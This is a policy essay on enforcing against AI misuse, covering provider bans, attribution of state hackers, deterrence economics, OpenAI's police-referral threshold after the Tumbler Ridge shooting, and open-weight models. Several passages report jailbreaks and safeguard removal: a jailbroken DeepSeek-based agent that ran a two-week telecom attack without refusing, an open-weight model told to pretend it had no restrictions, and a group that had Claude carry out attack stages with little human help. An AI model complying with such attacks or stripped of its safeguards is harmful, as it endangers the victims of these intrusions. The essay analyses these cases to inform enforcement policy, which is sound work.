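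Banned operators may also use another provider. OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its platform after a ban, which led Anthropic to an operation on Claude that produced political posts in Kenya. Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan government was involved, so the case is better evidence of how operators behave than of state protection. In Bangladesh, one man producing fake news for supporters of an opposition party rotated among 29 Claude accounts, and a government department should be able to manage at least as many.

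There is much less evidence about intelligence services. Anthropic doesn't say whether GTG-1002 or GTG-20006 returned. Either group may have stayed away, moved to another model, or come back more carefully, in which case it would look like a new customer to the provider. The provider can search for familiar habits, and Anthropic says it has set up monitoring for new accounts in several of these cases, but an organisation that knows why it was caught can change those habits.

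The companies could provide better evidence by reporting how many state-linked groups they detected returning within, say, six months of a ban, although this count would leave out groups that returned unnoticed.

### Attribution when skill is cheap

A company can ban someone for breaking its rules without knowing who employs them. But before a government can impose sanctions, expel diplomats or bring charges, it needs attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state is behind an activity.

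Investigators used to treat a technically skilled campaign against dozens of organisations as a sign of state involvement, because few criminals could write their own tools and attack so many targets at once. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal, because AI now does much of the skilled work. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties with stolen keys worked alone, but his campaign would previously have required a team.

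Suppose states are behind one in five of the campaigns an investigator examines, and their campaigns are 20 times as likely as others to look sophisticated. The odds that a state is behind a sophisticated-looking campaign are then 5 to 1, or about 83%. If AI improves other campaigns until state campaigns are only twice as likely to look sophisticated, the odds for the same campaign fall to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

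Investigators can also mistake a state-sponsored group for ordinary criminals if they examine only its tools. Anthropic says that one such group, GTG-1002, relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, not on custom malware.

According to Anthropic, intent now distinguishes states from other attackers better than skill does. But intent is easier to fake, so investigators who rely more on the choice of targets are easier to deceive. A criminal could not pretend to be a much better programmer than he was, but anyone can attack a Ukrainian ministry and leave a few comments in Russian.

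AI providers have evidence that other investigators lack. They can see what users ask for while they are still planning, and people who hide their location can still be careless about what they type. A municipal security bureau in China had Claude help it write briefings on dissidents, then turned the procedure into a staff manual. The templates and job titles in such requests can identify an institution even if the account is in a false name.

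The provider may not learn the user's exact relationship with the state. Anthropic investigated an operation that used Claude to recruit informants among people in contact with Uyghur fighters in Syria. It judged that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a member of a state security agency. A provider can ban the user without knowing which, but the distinction matters a good deal to a prosecutor or to a government deciding whom to sanction.

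### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked for patterns across 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour into broad tactics, such as avoiding detection, and specific techniques for achieving them. It recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

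Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. About 33% of accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% did in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

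A user's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what remained, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was no more informative. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives averages of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled.

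GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users and fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues say it stood out because it had built a system that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. A provider that investigated accounts in order of how many techniques they used could have reached GTG-1002 after less dangerous users.

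This is good evidence that a provider can't tell from users' skill which of them are dangerous. It is only indirect evidence about attribution, because the analysis doesn't give the number of accounts that belonged to states or test whether skill could have identified them. The accounts also aren't a random sample, because Anthropic chose them from a larger number of bans on the basis that it knew enough about their activities to classify them. A careful state group that revealed little is therefore less likely to be included. The claim that skill can no longer be used to identify states relies mainly on the judgement of Anthropic's investigators in individual cases.

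### Criminal charges and sanctions

Anthropic doesn't report an arrest in any of the state-linked cases above. Governments have spent longer trying to punish state hackers who did not use AI, and arrests are rare in those cases too.

In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies. In March 2017, they charged two officers of Russia's FSB security service and two other men over the theft of Yahoo users' data. In July 2018, they charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over interference in the 2016 presidential election. In March 2025, they charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two police officers and several employees of a hacking contractor. Of the 33 people charged in these four well-known cases, only Karim Baratov, a hacker for hire who lived in Canada, was in custody when prosecutors announced the charges. A US court later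 sentenced him to five years in prison.

These four cases are not a complete list, and some suspects are caught when they travel. Belgium arrested a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, in 2018 and extradited him to the United States, where he was sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Italian police arrested another Chinese man, Xu Zewei, in Milan in 2025 at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking for China's state security ministry.

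Even catching intelligence officers in the act may not lead to punishment. In April 2018, Dutch authorities found four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment near the headquarters of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. They had diplomatic passports, so the Netherlands sent them home. The United States charged all four that October. Wired reported in 2023 that one of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, had since become head of Sandworm, a Russian unit known for attacking Ukraine's power grid.

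Charges can be useful even without an arrest. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer's study of US criminal charges against state-linked hackers, treats such charges as one tool among several. An indictment can publicize evidence and support sanctions or diplomatic pressure, and it makes foreign travel risky for the people it names.

It is much harder to tell whether charges change what states do. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen since the middle of 2014, soon after the first indictment, but it thought several causes had contributed. China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, and in September 2015 its president agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies continued in later years, so any effect of the indictment was partial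 or temporary.

Sanctions have a similar record. In April 2021, the United States blamed the SVR for a large espionage campaign that exploited SolarWinds software. It expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned several technology companies that supported Russian intelligence. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that SVR hackers it calls Midnight Blizzard had broken into its executives' email. If Anthropic's cautious attribution of GTG-20006 is right, the group was still spying in 2026, with Claude's help. The sanctions may have limited the group's spying, but they didn't stop it.

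### What a ban can achieve without an arrest

The case for banning state-affiliated users depends on how much a provider can help their victims and hinder their work, since no one can count on punishing them.

Warning victims, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, has the clearest value. A warned organisation can change its passwords and look for intruders even if nobody identifies the hackers. The benefit is likely but unmeasured, because Anthropic hasn't published how many victims acted on its warnings.

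There is direct evidence that sharing intelligence helps providers find misuse on their own platforms. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the one in the Central African Republic. When a state group uses several models, each provider has a chance to spot it, but only if the providers talk to each other.

Lost time is harder to measure. If GTG-1002's operators did only 10 to 20% of the work, losing Claude would leave them with five to ten times as much to do for the same number of targets. That is an upper limit, because it assumes they could not get another account or model. In a short campaign, a delay of even a week might save some victims. The same delay would matter little to a missile programme that takes years, although a good engineer might be hard to replace.

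There is less evidence that bans force people to use weaker tools. The Chinese air-defence researcher probably ended up with a worse model, but nobody has compared his work before and after the ban. In the clearest cases, users settled for weaker models, such as Zhipu's, because of safeguards on the stronger model rather than bans.

Exposure seems most useful against influence operations, for the reasons above, and may be becoming less useful against hackers. A provider can publish the technical traces of a group's software so that others can recognise it, but GTG-20006 had an automatic way to change its software as soon as security products recognised it. Anthropic says this has shifted the burden back to defenders, who may now have to update their detection more often than the attackers have to think about being detected.

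A ban also prevents the provider from seeing what the user is doing. Anthropic says that AI companies now see signs of threats that even governments don't, and it learned about the Yemeni cell's failed rocket test because the cell asked Claude about it. After the ban, the cell could repair its rocket without revealing the work to Anthropic. Leaving the account open would have let Anthropic keep watching, but it would also have meant helping to build the rocket unless Claude refused every request.

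## When the threat of punishment deters, and when it does not

Many people who misuse AI models have no government protecting them, so the local police can arrest them if somebody identifies them. But an arrest often comes after the harm, so the threat of arrest has to deter people from trying.

Economists usually analyse such threats with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a potential criminal as someone weighing up a gamble. In the simplest version, the crime brings him a gain G, and with probability p he receives a punishment that he considers as bad as losing f dollars. The threat deters him if:

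p × f > G

Suppose a fraud would earn someone $50,000, and he thinks a prison sentence would be as bad as losing $1 million. If he has a 10% chance of going to prison, the expected loss is $100,000 and the fraud isn't worth it. If the chance is only 3%, the expected loss is $30,000 and he goes ahead.

The chance of punishment can easily be that low, because several things have to happen first:

p = P(noticed) × P(identified) × P(arrested) × P(convicted)

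Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. As an illustration, suppose the company notices half of all misusers, investigators identify 40% of those, police arrest 30% of the people identified, and courts convict half of the people arrested:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

None of these rates looks very low by itself, but together they leave only a 3% chance that a given crime is punished. At that rate, a ten-year sentence averages less than four months per crime. To deter the $50,000 fraud, the punishment would have to be as bad as losing about $1.7 million.

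Better monitoring may not raise p by much. If the company noticed 60% of misusers instead of 50%, p would rise to 3.6%. If police arrested 40% of the people identified instead of 30%, p would rise to 4%.

An arrest can also harm someone who is never convicted. Someone with a good career might consider the arrest alone as bad as losing $500,000. In the example he has a 6% chance of arrest, which adds $30,000 to his expected loss. The total is then $60,000, enough to deter him from the $50,000 fraud. The same threat doesn't deter a professional criminal who has no job or reputation to lose.

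### Why longer sentences add little

In Becker's formula, a government can halve the chance of punishment, double its severity, and deter people just as well. Since police are expensive, this suggests catching fewer criminals and punishing them more harshly. Becker recognised that real criminals seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, which in his model means they like taking risks.

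The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013 and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. His later chapter, *Deterrence*, describes five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law threatened some repeat offenders with at least 25 years in prison, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.

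The other two studies looked at young people who had just become old enough for adult courts to try them. In one, young men thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Durlauf and Nagin similarly found that long sentences are hard to justify as a deterrent and that moving money from prisons to police could probably reduce crime, though they called their conclusions tentative. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first as a deterrent, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, because researchers have seldom measured its effect and some people would rather get a prison sentence over with.

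Nobody seems to have tested whether the threat of punishment deters AI misuse, so all the evidence here comes from other offences. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's 2013 review, concludes that even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who think they have only a slim chance of getting caught. If that also holds for AI misuse, legislators can't make up for a 3% chance of punishment by lengthening sentences.

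Deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be punished. The blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes Nagin's observation that experienced offenders think the risk is lower than novices do, and that people who have avoided arrest worry about it less. Someone who loses five accounts without hearing from the police may reasonably conclude that nothing worse will happen. Frequent bans could therefore weaken the threat of prosecution unless some of them visibly lead to it.

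### Damage that nobody could pay for

The threat of a lawsuit can also deter people, because someone who expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when this threat works better than rules imposed beforehand.

Liability works badly when the wrongdoer can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. It has an advantage over regulation when the people taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does. It can also be cheaper to run, since courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

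Suppose a man with $50,000 does something that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but he can't lose more than $50,000, so his expected cost is at most $500. If there is also a 90% chance that nobody traces the damage to him, his expected cost is at most $50. He would have no financial reason to spend $1,000 on a precaution that eliminated the danger.

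A person who used an AI model to start an epidemic would be in a similar position. Prison partly solves this problem, since someone without money still has years of freedom to lose. But a person has only one lifetime, so a court can't punish a million deaths much more severely than it punishes ten.

An AI company has far more money, but the cost of a large enough disaster could exceed its assets too. The US Department of Transportation values the prevention of one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, an attack that killed a million people would cost over $13 trillion, more than any AI company could pay.

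OpenAI might also owe nothing. It has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). It argues that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. It also says that it had no duty to warn the police, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because it is a service. Until courts settle these questions, it's hard to say how much the threat of lawsuits influences AI companies.

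Shavell's other two conditions favour liability. OpenAI knows more about ChatGPT than a regulator does, and rules imposed beforehand would burden millions of harmless users. He thought liability and regulation were often best used together. For mass-casualty misuse, though, the inability to pay seems to decide the matter in favour of regulation, because a rule can prevent an attack even if no one could afford to compensate the victims.

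### Attackers who don't respond to the threat

Becker's model assumes that criminals want to avoid punishment, but someone who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear it. The Tumbler Ridge attacker shot herself. The man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about ammunition also shot himself. In May 2025, a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. US prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

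The threat of prison may still deter people who help such an attacker. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying chemicals for the Palm Springs bomb, and he had apparently not planned to die in the explosion. An attacker who can't get the help he needs may have to give up. An AI model could weaken this protection if it replaces a human helper who would have feared prison.

Ideological attackers may value their cause more than their freedom, and some welcome a trial as a chance to publicise it. Japan's death penalty did not stop the religious group Aum Shinrikyo from releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan later executed 13 of the group's members. Ideological attackers may still care whether they succeed, so if they think the police will probably stop them beforehand, they may choose an easier target or a simpler weapon, even if no punishment would make them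 abandon the cause.

People who act on impulse may never compare the gain with the risk. A teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate probably doesn't consider what a court might do months later. Nagin describes people as deterrable only if they pay attention to the threat of sanctions.

Deterrence can therefore work quite well for some crimes and badly for others. Suppose 1,000 people are considering a crime and the threat of punishment stops 900 of them. That may prevent roughly 90% of the damage if the crime is fraud. But if it is mass murder, the remaining 100 probably include most of the people who were serious about it, and one of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Police can still arrest an attacker who can't be deterred, but only if they learn about him in time to stop him.

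### What prosecutors have achieved

Courts in several countries have convicted people of crimes that involved AI:

| Country and year of sentence | Crime | Sentence | How the offender came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2024 | Ryuki Hayashi used generative AI to write a form of ransomware | Three years in prison, suspended for four | Police found the program while investigating him for something else |
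| United Kingdom, 2024 | Hugh Nelson used software with AI features to turn photographs of real children into abuse images | 18 years, which also covered other serious offences | He offered to make images for an undercover police officer |
| South Korea, 2024 | Two men made and spread sexual deepfakes of women, including fellow graduates of Seoul National University | Ten years and four years at the first trial | Victims complained, and an activist infiltrated their online chats |
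| Spain, 2024 | Fifteen minors in Almendralejo spread AI-generated nude images of local girls | One year's probation | The girls' families went to the police |

None of these cases seems to have started with a report from an AI provider. They are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often such reports start cases. But in three of the four, the offender was discovered because he sold the images, shared them or boasted about them to others. Someone working alone towards a single attack might give the police no such opportunity.

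Hayashi's case is the exception, since police apparently found his program before anyone had used it. That was partly luck, because they might not have looked at his computer if he had not come to their attention for another offence.

Sentences for AI-enabled fraud are harder to find. In October 2024, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that used deepfakes and took about $46 million, but arrest is only one step in Becker's probability of punishment. A prosecution can also fail after police identify the right person. Steven Kramer admitted arranging phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary, but a jury acquitted him in 2025. The US communications regulator had separately fined him $6 million.

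Reports from AI providers have led to some arrests, including Darren Zhou's in Florida. Rijo notes that OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that its referrals were disrupting violent plots, and linked to news reports about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a farmer in Brazil. The farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt.

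Police are also asking OpenAI for more data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 309 requests in the second half of 2025, counting those for account data, conversations and emergencies, and 794 in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show how many investigations began with OpenAI, but they suggest that its records are becoming more useful for convicting people, even when police first hear about a suspect from someone else.

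### When a ban becomes a police report

US law requires a provider to report child sexual abuse material once it knows of an apparent violation. OpenAI's reports may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim. The company largely decides for itself whether to refer threats of violence to the police, which helps explain why its child-safety reports far outnumber its police referrals.

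In 2025, OpenAI's stated rule allowed human reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. That June, about a dozen employees debated the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026). OpenAI says it did not report her because it saw no credible or imminent planning.

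The shooting took place on 10 February 2026. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that police confirmed OpenAI contacted them afterwards. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company discovered the attacker's second account only after police released her name. Its system for detecting banned users who return had failed to detect her.

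O'Leary also said OpenAI had changed its threshold for referrals. It would still look for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it had banned in June. OpenAI published the same approach in April.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have begun loosening them before the shooting. If so, rechecking old bans against the new criteria might have brought the account to police attention in time. Her letter gives no exact dates, so the timing is uncertain. According to a statement from the minister's office, reported in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, OpenAI has since reviewed past cases and is in direct contact with the Canadian police's cybercrime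 centre. The office said it was too soon to call these measures sufficient.

British Columbia's government alleges in a lawsuit that one call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Police already knew the attacker from earlier contacts over her mental health, and nearly eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae. A call would at least have given the police a reason to look at her again.

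CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with limited redactions, despite OpenAI's objections. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* gives the release date as 8 December. If released, the logs could help outsiders judge whether OpenAI applied its old threshold reasonably, which is a different question from whether the threshold was right.

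The word "imminent" remains a problem for slower crimes. OpenAI now says it would refer an account that it banned almost eight months before an attack, so it must be reading the word quite loosely. A biological attack could take at least as long to prepare, and a rule designed for violent conversations could easily miss an attacker who asks technical questions without ever threatening anyone. OpenAI can still report such a user, but outsiders can tell little from its published threshold about when it would.

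### The privacy case against reporting more users

A lower threshold would send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning serious violence. A monitor that flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 450 dangerous people and about 500,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then passed on 90% of the dangerous cases and dismissed 99% of the harmless ones, the police would receive reports on about 405 dangerous people and 5,000 harmless ones, or about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one.

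These numbers are only illustrative, but real reviewers face the same difficulty. Many people write about violence because they are angry, frightened or working on a novel. An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. People who expect their conversations to reach the police may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to get help. Others may move to a model that nobody monitors.

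The Brazilian case shows how much a referral can harm someone before a trial. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may also have saved a child's life, but it would be a mistake to count every referral that leads to an arrest as a success.

Police normally need legal authority to demand someone's private messages, but a company's referral can give them the messages without a judge's approval. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when companies may disclose users' communications, but in the December ruling the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts decide that it doesn't, people may have less protection when they confide in a chatbot than when they write an email.

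Companies need not keep referrals to a minimum, but a lower threshold needs better evidence behind it. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that nobody outside a company can tell whether a private threshold works. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says the government and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That could add independent judgement, but it would also show private conversations to more people.

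Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would make AI companies reduce the risk of harmful conversations and adopt protocols for users in crisis, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). It had not become law by late September. Bruno wants the regulator to be able to inspect the evidence behind companies' safety plans, and users to be able to challenge decisions.

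OpenAI has promised a public safety report in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country. The most useful figures would be the number of referrals in which police found a real danger, the number in which they found none, and the number of users who hurt someone after the company decided not to report them. The company would need police help to compile these figures.

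## Open-weight and stolen models run outside the developer's control

OpenAI could report Darren Zhou because his messages passed through its servers. If he had sent them to an open-weight model on his own computer, no company would have seen them. The police might still have caught him, because he also threatened his former girlfriend directly. But someone who only wants technical help doesn't have to contact anyone else, so the police may never hear of him.

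### What is missing at each step

A model on the user's own hardware runs without contacting its developer, so the developer has no log to monitor, no account to close and no customer to refer to the police. If investigators suspect the user for some other reason, they can't get his conversations by serving a warrant on the developer.

The developer also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. A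 developer can stop offering such a model, but people keep the copies they already have. When the company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other users uploaded it again.

Some developers of open-weight models acknowledge that they lose control of a model once they publish it. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that makes the GLM series, helped write safety guidelines with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. These guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), warn that developers can't watch how people use a published model or trace misuse to its source. Users can also remove any hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-generated, which makes harm harder to investigate.

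All of this applies in full only when the user runs the model himself. Many people use open-weight models on somebody else's computers, where some enforcement is still possible:

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who could read the requests | Who could cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Another company's service | That company | That company |
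| A server the user rents | Normally only the user, though the server's owner knows who pays | The server's owner |
| The user's own computer | Only the user | Nobody |

A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can keep logs, ban people and report them, as OpenAI does. But it doesn't have to, and a user can choose the company that monitors its users least.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes the security company Bitsight's study of thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and participants on Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. The posts are better evidence that criminals are interested in these models than that they use them, and jailbreaks were still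 the most popular topic.

### How common altered models are

Users can often remove an open-weight model's filters and safety training at little cost. Researchers have tried to make models that resist such changes, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that others have reversed these protections too. It calls the available techniques immature.

Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Only one person needs the skill to alter a model, because that person can publish the result for others to download.

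These counts don't measure how many people misuse altered models. A novelist may download one because the original refused to write a murder scene, and some of the services sold to criminals are scams. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* covers a study of services that sell "unrestricted" AI for hacking, conducted by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers examined the leaked code of one service, which had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. The service used an ordinary open-weight Mistral model with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertised hacking features didn't exist, and the model mostly summarised public articles about security.

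### Two cases and how they came to light

In May 2024, US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. Instagram had reported an account that allegedly sent such images to a 15-year-old boy. The report led investigators to Anderegg's laptop, where they said they found images and the prompts used to make them. In February 2025, a judge dismissed the possession charge, holding that the US Constitution protects private possession of obscene images at home if no real child appears in them. He let the other charges go ahead, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

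Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a second case, based on research that the security company Malbear Labs published in November 2026. An attacker used an agent based on DeepSeek Flash to hack a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations on its systems for more than two weeks. He typed brief instructions and checked in from time to time. Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 transcripts. The agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but it is unclear from the published account whether anyone confirmed this with the victims.

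It's unclear where the DeepSeek model was running. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have read his requests and closed his account. If he ran the model himself, nobody could have done either. Malbear discovered the attack because the attacker had left the transcripts in an unprotected folder on the internet.

In both cases, the record of what the user asked came from the user's side. A local model can leave a very detailed log, but investigators have to find the computer first, and a more careful user would delete the log.

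### What enforcement remains

Criminal law still applies to the harmful act. Extortion is a crime whether the extortionist used Claude, an altered GLM model or no AI at all. But when the model runs locally, the developer can't notice the crime, so the police have to learn about it from a victim, a witness or the criminal's own mistakes, as they did with Hugh Nelson, who offered to make abuse images for an undercover officer. In Becker's formula, this lowers the probability of punishment, though not necessarily to zero.

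Legislators can also ban the model itself. In 2025, the UK government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Such a law could help prosecutors once police have searched someone's computer, but it would not give police a new reason to search it. The ban would also be hard to extend to general-purpose models, because the same model can write both malicious software and the tools that defend against it.

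Websites that distribute models can take down altered versions. Removal affects the people who publish these versions and makes the models harder for newcomers to find. It probably stops some teenagers from making deepfakes, but it has no effect on anyone who already has a copy.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make companies that deploy modified models pay for damage their products cause. A company selling a companion chatbot built on an altered model therefore has a reason to test it. But Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse. The paper also identifies a gap in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing a model's safeguards takes too little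 computing power to qualify.

Takedowns and commercial duties don't affect a lone user at home who already has the model. Only criminal law can, and only if something other than the model draws police attention.

### How far open models lag behind

How much this matters depends on what the freely available models can do. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general capability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months is the age of the closed model that an open one can match, so it can be short even when the newest closed models are much better.

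In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers.

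AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities, such as those in biology. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and it treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It does not predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than earlier ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

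Newer estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The Russian study of criminal services gives a lag of 5 to 13 months for hacking.

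The lag may also soon grow. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November article in Tom's Hardware, says Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have improved their defences against distillation. If so, the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic struggled to ban may have kept the lag short.

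For some harms, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones makes no difference. Free image models can already produce a convincing deepfake, so it hardly matters to the victim whether a closed model could make a better one. The lag matters most for tasks that only the best models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software.

### The substitution argument

Banning someone from a hosted model protects people only to the extent that the model helps him more than any model he can run himself. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of carrying out a crime without AI, 20% with the best hosted model and 17% with the best open-weight model. If no open-weight model existed, the ban would reduce his chance by ten percentage points. Because he can switch to the open-weight model, the ban reduces it by only three. When somebody releases an open-weight model as good as the hosted one, the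 ban no longer reduces his chance at all.

If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, even a perfect ban can delay an attacker by at most about six months. That may give an intended victim time to fix its software.

The behaviour of banned users is mixed evidence for this argument. The Chinese researcher who wrote software for attacking air defences had a model on his own network but used Claude, presumably because it was better. Bitsight found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. If open-weight models were just as good, the tool's customers would have less reason to use stolen keys. But the key's owner pays the bill, so some customers may be using stolen keys to save money.

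Some people conclude that bans matter mainly when a company's newest model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can. If so, a company that has to choose should focus its investigators' time on its best model and on the capabilities that open-weight models lack. Other bans are still useful because many people will give up before they work out how to run a model themselves, and because the company learns about new kinds of misuse from its investigations.

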